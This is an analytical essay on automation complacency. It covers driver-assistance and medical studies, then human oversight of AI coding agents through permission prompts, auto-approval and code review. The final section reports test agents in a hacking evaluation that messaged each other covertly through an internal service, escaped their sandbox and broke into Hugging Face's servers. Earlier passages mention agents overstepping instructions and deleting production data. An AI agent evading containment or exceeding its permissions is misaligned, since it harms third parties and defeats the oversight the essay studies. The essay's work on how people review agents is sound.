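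The NTSB cited laboratory research, including the 1993 gauge experiments, to support its diagnosis, as it had in the Royal Majesty report. Its findings therefore show what complacency can look like at work, but they are not independent evidence that reliable machines cause it.

Uber had also reduced its checking. Each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It explained that a new tablet made recording easier and that single operators let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice hazards or phone use.

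The cars had cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the footage. Uber said it did occasional spot checks, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and fired nine. The second person in the car was the most likely witness to a violation, so removing that person probably also made phone use harder to detect.

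The operator had a clean record. No colleague had reported her, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Yet she spent about a third of her final trip looking down.

Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. None of the 37 crashes and incidents Uber had recorded across its fleet since September 2016 involved hitting a pedestrian. By the rule of three, 50,000 trips without such a collision put the risk below about 1 in 17,000 per trip, which still allows for as many as three in the next 50,000 trips. The record also reflected how the car and its operators performed together. Operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and for most of those trips Uber may have had two people in the car to deal with them.

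### How far the shuttle lessons apply

The Tempe crash involved both a person who stopped watching and a company that removed safeguards, so it is a good case for examining whether lessons from the shuttle accidents apply to automation. Most of the parallels with NASA are in how the company behaved.

Uber removed several layers of protection, each for a reason that made some sense by itself. It switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. It delayed hard braking because its own software gave false alarms, and it removed the second operator so that it could run more cars. Each decision made safety depend more on the person behind the wheel. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and found that its standard braking would have avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in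 the other three. Uber's decisions fit Rasmussen's account of how separate shortcuts can together remove a whole defence.

Uber's self-driving division also had no separate safety department, and its head of operations served as its safety manager. NASA's safety staff similarly lacked independence before the Columbia shuttle accident.

Vaughan's theory fits less well, because the NTSB does not describe Uber examining a warning sign and formally accepting it. Uber fired half of the people it caught using their phones, so it had not decided that phone use was acceptable, but it treated each case as one person's misconduct and seldom looked for others. Unlike the shuttle engineers, who studied their evidence and misjudged it, Uber hardly watched the video it had of its operators.

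The repeated losses of the GPS signal on the Royal Majesty are closer to normalization of deviance. The crew called them "chopping" and had a workaround, much as NASA came to treat foam strikes on the shuttle as a "turnaround" issue. But the cruise line did try to fix the problem by moving the antenna in February 1995, and the officers then complained much less often. The antenna's new cable ran across an open roof where people could trip over it, though the NTSB could not establish what had pulled it loose.

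It is also unclear whether past success led Uber to relax. Uber said it used one operator for efficiency and because of the new tablet, and the NTSB quotes no manager who cited the cars' safety record. The 50,000 trips may have made this feel safer, but on this evidence the pressure to test more cars explains the decision at least as well.

The comparison with the shuttle program is limited mainly by how much time people had to decide. NASA's managers had weeks or months to judge an anomaly, so an independent reviewer with good data could have changed their decision. The operator in Tempe had a few seconds, which was too short for any outside review. The shuttle lessons apply to Uber's decisions months earlier about how many people to put in each car and whether to check on them. The laboratory research on divided attention is more relevant to the person watching the road.

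These two accidents cannot show how common such failures are. The NTSB did not investigate the trips on which an operator watched a phone and arrived safely, and the 18 violations that Uber found are a minimum because Uber rarely checked. To learn how often people stop monitoring, and whether this increases over time, researchers have to film ordinary drivers.

### Four weeks with a Volvo

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, lent Volvo sedans to volunteers around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had a system called Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane, but the driver must still watch the road and hold the wheel. Cameras recorded what the drivers did.

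IIHS first reported the results in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), then corrected them after finding errors in how analysts had coded the video. In the corrected results, the ten Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

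Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reanalysed that group and added two more, for a total of 29 drivers. They measured how much of the time drivers were doing something else with their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. Volvo dealers had updated the software between groups, so the researchers analysed each group separately. The table covers driving above 25 mph on highways with controlled access:

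| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Total hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| Time on other activities with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Time on other activities with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Time on other activities driving manually, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
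| Time on other activities driving manually, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

In groups A and B, drivers using Pilot Assist were at first less distracted than when they drove manually. By the second half of the month they were more distracted, and the time they spent on other activities had more than tripled, which is consistent with growing complacency.

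But the increases in groups A and B come from very little driving. Group A's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined total of about one hour in the last two weeks, so 6.2 percent is less than four minutes with both hands off the wheel. Group B's increase amounts to about nine minutes of distraction. It came from activities like eating and grooming, and a few drivers could account for much of it. The group's use of phones and screens fell. The researchers' statistical model estimated that the odds of distraction in group A rose by a factor of 3.3, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.96 to 11.2, which includes no change.

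The increase in hands-free driving in group A is better supported. The estimated odds rose by a factor of about 10, with an interval from 2.7 to 33. The figure of 17 in the 2020 correction should be interpreted cautiously, because in the later analysis it compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the last two weeks, not with the start of the study. The increase did not occur in group B, whose drivers almost never let go of the wheel.

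Group C supplied most of the data and showed no clear increase in distraction. From the start, its drivers were distracted for about a third of the time with Pilot Assist, roughly twice as much as when driving manually. They may have relaxed sooner because they used the system more, averaging two hours each in the first two weeks, compared with about ten minutes in group A. If most of the change happened in the first few days, a two-week average would hide it. But IIHS also recruited group C from people who drove more on highways, and researchers emphasized the system's benefits when training them, while the other groups heard more about its limits. These explanations can't be separated using the study's data.

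The study also had no control group that drove the same cars for a month without automation. Comparing each person's automated and manual driving partly addresses this, since a habitual snacker will snack in both. However, drivers chose when to turn Pilot Assist on. Someone who already wanted to eat may have switched it on to do so, in which case the automation didn't cause the distraction. Distraction during manual driving also rose in groups A and C, which suggests that people were partly getting used to the car or the cameras.

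Even a real rise in distraction would not prove that drivers were paying too little attention, because on a quiet highway a car that steers itself may need less watching than one that does not. The researchers did not measure crashes or count the system errors each driver missed, so there is no detection rate to compare with the laboratory results. The argument that these drivers were too relaxed depends on the system's design, which leaves the driver to handle unexpected objects and system failures.

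### Learning to satisfy the attention reminder

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) observed 14 drivers for a month in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. None had used partial automation before. Autopilot steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, and it actively checks on the driver.

At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by detecting whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. If it detected no turning, it displayed a reminder. If the driver did not respond soon enough, the warnings became louder and more urgent, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

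IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the volunteers drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 percent.

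Video showed that the drivers had become less attentive, although the count of escalated warnings alone suggested the opposite. Around the time of each reminder, they increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They had learned how long they could wait before nudging it, and they let go again sooner once the reminder stopped.

This is a clearer example of adaptation than the Volvo study, because the drivers' responses became faster while their attention got worse. But the sample is small. Only 72 warnings escalated during the month, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts, so one or two people could have a large effect on the 64 percent figure. The researchers concentrated on the moments around the warnings, which are a poor guide to attention during the rest of the drive. Because every driver had the reminders, the results do not show whether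 drivers would have been more or less attentive without them.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how well doctors in Poland performed without the AI once they had begun using it for some of their patients. The study concerns a possible loss of skill, which is easy to mistake for complacency.

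Nineteen experienced doctors at four centres performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors had no AI to oversee in the examinations the study compared, so they could not have been checking it too little. If AI caused the decline, it did so by weakening their ability to search for growths themselves, or their habit of doing so. Bainbridge described this loss of manual skill, which would matter most when the AI is unavailable or wrong. To measure complacency, researchers would have to look at examinations done with the AI on and count how often the doctors also missed a growth that the AI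 had missed.

Even the loss of skill is uncertain, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that statistical adjustment did not capture. The centres were also busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period (734 of them using AI) compared with 795 in the earlier one, and hurried or tired doctors might find fewer growths whether or not they had used AI. A comparison with similar clinics that became equally busy without adopting AI would help to separate the effect of AI from that of workload.

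## People reviewing the actions of AI agents

Someone who works with an AI agent often gets a permission prompt before each risky step, whereas a ship's officer or a driver has to notice a fault unprompted. For a long time, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, prompted users by default to approve each command before running it. A person who reads every prompt has a chance to stop a dangerous command before it does harm, and another chance to find mistakes when reviewing the finished work.

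### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers wrote that repeatedly clicking "approve" leads to approval fatigue. Anthropic later tested how well people review prompts and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

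Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions before they run, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Anthropic reported how often the testers and the check disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
| --- | --- | --- |
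| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A tester working behind the automated check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it accounts for few of the failures. If testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and would still have approved more than 870.

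Part of the decline may also reflect differences between the testers who saw the command early and those who saw it late. People who approve prompts without reading them get through more prompts, so testers who had already answered 50 may have been careless from the start. Anthropic did not report randomly assigning testers in advance to see the command at the 10th or the 60th prompt, which would have ruled this out.

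### Fatigue, trust and low stakes

A tester who has approved fifty harmless commands may be tired of reading them or may have concluded that the agent is safe. Each routine prompt increases both fatigue and trust, so this study cannot separate them. An experiment could do so by giving some testers a break, which should reduce only fatigue, and showing others an obvious mistake by the agent, which should reduce only trust.

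Low stakes might explain why so few people stopped the command even early on. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. In a survey of software practitioners about permission prompts, 82.2 percent said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*). But the testers knew they were under evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual.

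The dangerous command was also rare, and people searching for rare targets miss many of them even when no machine is helping. Reviewers did much better in an experiment with fewer prompts and more frequent problems. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that handled everyday matters such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request. People who were asked to approve each action separately blocked about 60 percent of those seven.

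The two rates are not directly comparable, because Yan's participants had first practised on similar examples and the actions they reviewed differed from the programmers' shell commands. But Yan's result shows that people do not inevitably approve nearly everything an agent proposes.

Anthropic had a stake in its study's result. A week after publishing the findings, it began making the automated check the default on most of its plans, and poor performance by human reviewers supported that change. Its article did not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were a kind the check is especially good at catching. In an earlier Anthropic test, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

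In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. He also pointed out that the check would have let through 11 percent of the commands.

A modest bias in the choice of commands could not explain the whole gap between 13.6 and 89 percent. The 13.6 percent figure is much less certain as an estimate of how developers behave when their own files are at risk. Anthropic could check this by repeating the test on people's real projects, with their consent.

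### Code that looks finished

Reviewing finished work gives people more time, but they still miss a lot. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three. In every round, a coding agent produced one correct solution, one that failed the supplied tests, and one that passed them despite a defect. In a billing task, for example, the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The experimenters had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

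The programmers failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects for which the experimenters had results. In 34 of those cases, or 79 percent, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager could not have used it to decide which code needed further review.

The experimenters traced what each programmer had done before handing over the code:

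| What happened | Unresolved defects |
| --- | --- |
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only a general check, such as asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one present | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In most of these cases, the programmers had checked something beyond the required tests. But asking an agent to check its own code, or rerunning the supplied example, would not reveal the refund error. A programmer could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, then checking whether the balance was zero. The five programmers who produced this evidence but misread it resemble the students in the life-support experiments who opened the right readings but did not absorb what they showed.

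Lack of skill probably explains some of the misses. Beginners resolved 16.7 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Beginners who cannot think of a test for refunds need help with programming, which a warning about complacency will not provide.

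The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Longer checking may have helped, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing what they found. The stakes were also low, and one participant said, "For a high-stakes task, I would check more."

### How long one visible failure keeps people alert

Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure made people more careful on later tasks. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a single correct task can undo the effect of a visible failure.

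The samples are too small to support that conclusion firmly. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the defects varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. The gap remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Another reason for doubt is that programmers resolved about 39 percent of silent defects when the defect came before the visible failure in a round. If the failure made people alert and the alertness then wore off, they should have returned to roughly that level, not dropped to 9 percent. Either a success after a failure makes people unusually trusting, or the number was unusually low because of those six people and their tasks. In the life-support experiments, by contrast, students who had seen the aid make one early mistake kept checking carefully through as many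 as 20 correct diagnoses.

The improvement between rounds is based on more data. After the first round, the experimenters showed the programmers how their three solutions had done. In the next round, the programmers resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They made extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice with the tasks could account for some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

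### What users approve in everyday work

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Carelessness could produce a rate this high, but the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, a reviewer who stops every dangerous command and one who stops none will have approval rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. The experiment with planted commands is therefore more informative than data from millions of ordinary approval decisions.

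Anthropic had reported an approval rate of 93 percent in its earlier engineering post, so refusals fell from 7 percent of prompts to 3 percent. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer things worth refusing.

The same users reject plans for whole tasks more often than they reject individual commands. They turn down 39 percent of plans, so they clearly do not accept whatever the agent proposes. But this comparison does not show that they should refuse more commands, because a plan may deserve rejection just for taking a clumsy approach. Plans are also easier to read than shell commands and come up less often.

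Developers' reasons for stepping in fit this difference. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65 percent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, 54 percent because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Agents may misunderstand tasks more often than they try anything destructive, so these percentages could reflect what developers encounter as well as what they look for.

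Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any command and another 43 percent had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62 percent had switched off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

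A standing permission differs from approval fatigue because one decision applies to every later command it covers. A user who has given Python a standing permission will not see a prompt for a dangerous Python program, even if they are more alert the next day. The permission may have been reasonable for the project where the user granted it but much less so for a later one.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check.

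This comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it does not measure the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of automated ones, the overall rate of serious harm would be 0.063 percent for manual sessions and 0.072 percent for automated ones, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Anthropic did not report how often it flagged each kind of session. Users may also have chosen different settings for different kinds of work.

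### Prompts that even a careful reader cannot judge

A user can read a prompt carefully and still not know what the command will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions go ahead without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt lacked the information they needed to decide (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a Python setup file looks routine, but approving it lets any code hidden in the file run.

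People post about disasters more readily than about prompts that worked, so these reports cannot show how often review fails. They do suggest that the 1,053-tester study left out a difficult part of the job. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, so a tester could have recognized them by reading. When a command's danger lies in another file, even a fresh and suspicious reader may approve it. The harm would then be due to the prompt's design, and more attention would help only if the user opened the file.

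### What developers say about their own checking

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 developers about permission prompts. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7 percent said they read prompts carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time.

The researchers also interviewed 18 practitioners. One had worried about permissions at first but found that the agent kept asking for similar ones: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another complained about having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the purpose of working faster. In the survey, 31.8 percent said they watched the agent less closely after it had performed reliably. Others said they checked less because of deadlines or the number of prompts, which would have that effect even if they trusted the agent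 no more than before.

Developers also try to save their attention for dangerous requests. More than three quarters said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. This is sensible if they can do it. However, 70.1 percent of the practitioners also said they paid close attention to permissions, while only 13.6 percent of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. These were different people in different situations, so the survey answers are not necessarily wrong. But people can misjudge how well they have checked, as the programmers who handed over defective code with high confidence did.

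Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewing code cannot fully replace reviewing actions, because an agent that reads a password file or deletes a backup may leave no trace in the code. Only 20 percent of the developers kept or audited a log of the agent's actions, so most would have trouble finding such an action later.

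Developers who knew about the risks of agents tended to review the agents' actions less closely. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear more such stories and approve more freely, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some developers may also have learned about incidents because they approved actions freely. The survey was taken at one time, so it cannot show which came first.

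Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving a familiar action without close review can be reasonable when little is at stake. This is harder to defend when an agent asks to read secrets or other sensitive files, yet 21 percent of developers often approve such requests without looking at them closely. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These findings suggest that people relax their review even where mistakes could do serious harm.

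Based on their interviews, Salerno and colleagues warn about permission systems that learn from a user's past decisions and start approving similar requests automatically. If the user was clicking through prompts because they were tired, such a system will turn those approvals into a lasting rule.

### Two readings of rising auto-approval

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without any permission prompts, in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working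 until it stops.)

The rise in auto-approval looks like growing complacency. Nothing bad happens for a few hundred sessions, so users stop checking. This matches what a third of Salerno's respondents said about reliable agents, and it resembles the behavior of the drivers who took their hands off the wheel more often as they got used to Autopilot.

Anthropic interprets the same figures as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each step in advance and seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. This approach makes sense in software, where people can test the result and undo most changes. In Anthropic's separate data on agents that other companies had built with its models, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest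 tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Some reduction in supervision may therefore have been justified.

The tester study also gives this second reading some support. A reviewer who, after 50 prompts, stops only 5 percent of dangerous commands loses little protection by turning the prompts off, and could spend the time testing the agent's work. Auto-approval could then be sensible, because complacency had already made the prompts nearly useless as a check.

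The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful monitoring than it seems. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 percent of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other three reasons in the top five were that users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a dangerous action was not in the top five, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

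Switching off prompts can also increase interruptions without any increase in vigilance. For example, a user who sees three prompts in each turn and refuses 3 percent of them will refuse something in about 9 percent of turns. After switching to auto-approval, that user can object only by interrupting. If refusals were not previously counted as interruptions, the recorded rate will rise even if the user catches the same number of problems or somewhat fewer.

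Anthropic notes two other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and new users may approve each action because that was the default setting. The study also compared people with different amounts of experience, and the most experienced were unusually heavy users. It included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more inclined to use auto-approval from the start than people who used the agent once a week.

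Even users who monitor an agent closely may notice harm too late to prevent it. In the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, users noticed the harm immediately in 83 percent of the cases where the timing was clear. Yet the loss was partly or wholly permanent in 40 percent of the reports with information about recovery. A user can interrupt an agent that is rewriting a program in the wrong style, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone can react.

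Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more freedom more often approved actions without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. However, 57 percent of all the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The researchers suggest that people who do this may review prompts less closely, but they have not yet tested this.

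### The same dispute over code review

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about people who review agents' finished code. They followed 400 reviewers of open-source software through 11,429 reviews of changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8 percent in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews.

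In the same software projects, the approval rate for agents' changes rose during the first half of 2025 while the rate for changes written by people fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone. Easier reviews are also an unlikely explanation for the rise, because the agents' changes did not get smaller.

Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers became habituated and inspected less after repeated good experiences. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would have approved more changes but kept inspecting them as closely. The drop in comments does not establish habituation, because reviewers often comment when they find something wrong. If the agents' code improved, reviewers who read it as carefully as before would also approve more of it and write fewer comments. The agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge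 that they did not directly measure code quality.

Reviewers' typical response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes the time a change waited in a queue, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading. The increase is some evidence that reviewers were busier, which could also explain less careful reviews.

### What data would decide between the readings

Approvals, comments and interruptions cannot settle the dispute, because they depend on how often the agent makes mistakes as well as on how carefully people check. Researchers need the detection rate for the same people as they gain experience. For users of auto-approval, the two readings predict different results:

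| Measurement | Growing complacency | Change from approving to monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of harmful actions the user catches, with experience | Falls | Stays level or rises |
| Time between a harmful action and the user's response | Grows | Stays short |
| Where users turn on auto-approval | In risky and safe work alike | Mainly where they can test and undo the result |
| Interruptions after switching, for tasks of equal difficulty | Mostly about speed or convenience | More often about errors and unwanted actions |

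To measure the share of defects that code reviewers catch, researchers could plant defects, with the projects' consent, or have a second team recheck changes that the reviewers handled early and late in their experience with agents.

Anthropic has most of what it needs to study auto-approval. It can follow users across sessions, and its tester study showed that experimenters can display a dangerous command without running it. With users' consent, it could put a simulated harmful action in the activity log of people who use auto-approval, and show an equivalent approval prompt to people who approve each step. Repeating this after 10, 100 and 750 sessions would show whether experienced users still catch the agent's mistakes, and whether they catch them in time to prevent damage.

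## Companies relaxing their controls on AI agents

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies were repeating NASA's mistake. Language models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when someone is attacking them. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Vendors let agents act on such material anyway. Usually nothing goes wrong, so vendors and their customers become less careful. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes Rehberger's central claim that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

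A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety from attackers than of safety from faulty seals. The rule of three assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, but an attacker picks the input most likely to cause a failure. An agent's success on a thousand harmless web pages is little evidence of how it will handle one written by an attacker. Attackers may also wait until agents control something worth stealing.

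Willison had worried for some time that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused serious economic harm. He uses the popular meaning of normalization of deviance, which is ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards and getting away with it. To show that AI vendors fit Vaughan's meaning, Rehberger would need evidence that they had once treated such risks as warnings under their own standards and later reclassified them. A vendor that knowingly released a risky product from the start would not fit Vaughan's meaning, because its standards did not change over time.

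### Amazon's objection to constant approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, has used the same concept to argue against relying on human approval. In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), Brandwine said people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after many false ones, and said Amazon prefers to use human approval only where it is absolutely needed.

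The hospital example is closer to approval fatigue than to what happened at NASA, where engineers examined the damage and formally accepted it. Brandwine gave no measurements in the interview. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers supports the claim that reviewers get worse, but not the claim that they start out doing well, because the testers stopped only about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session.

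A report by The Next Web on Brandwine's remarks describes Amazon's alternative. Amazon gives each agent its own identity in the activity logs and holds the person who deployed it responsible for what it does. It also bans some destructive actions, caps each agent's privileges and narrows them further for each task. These limits can prevent harm such as the deletion of a database, whereas identifying who is responsible only helps afterward.

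After outages on its retail site, which Roytburg (2026) covered in March, Amazon also required more reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. One problem had come from advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The added reviews are compatible with Brandwine's position if the engineers review a few important changes and have time to think about them.

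In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) agree that people often oversee agents badly, but they blame much of this on how developers design agents. Companies tell users to check an agent's work without giving them the tools to do it. If that is right, a company whose reviewers keep missing problems should consider redesigning the review before dropping it.

### A test based on Vaughan's account

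Vaughan's account of the shuttle suggests four questions for deciding whether a company has normalized deviance:

1. Did the company have a stated standard?
2. Did repeated anomalies breach it?
3. Did the company formally review the anomalies and accept them?
4. Did the accepted level become the baseline for judging the next anomaly?

The O-ring history meets all four conditions. A company that never had a standard may have been reckless, but it had nothing to drift from. If nobody reviewed the anomalies, staff may have missed them, and better monitoring would help more than a stricter review board. A single bad decision that nobody uses as a precedent is also different from a gradual change in what the company tolerates.

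A company can meet all four conditions and still be right. For example, engineers who discover that a part can safely tolerate more heat than they thought should raise its limit. The reason for accepting an anomaly also matters. Passing a test that could have revealed the danger is a good reason. A few months without harm is a poor one if even a serious risk would probably have caused no harm in that time.

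### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and without the safeguards used in its released products, to measure the models' full abilities. Safety therefore depended heavily on the sandboxes.

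In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier warnings. Many of them involved Artifactory, an internal service that supplied agents with software packages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents used Artifactory to leave each other messages and reach the internet | One team saw some of this activity |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
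| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity crashed Artifactory, and responders found that its administrator controls had been compromised | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked known weaknesses |
| July 7 | Artifactory was running again with the new restrictions | Resumed the hacking evaluations |
| July 8–13 | Agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the intrusion at the time |

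Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20.

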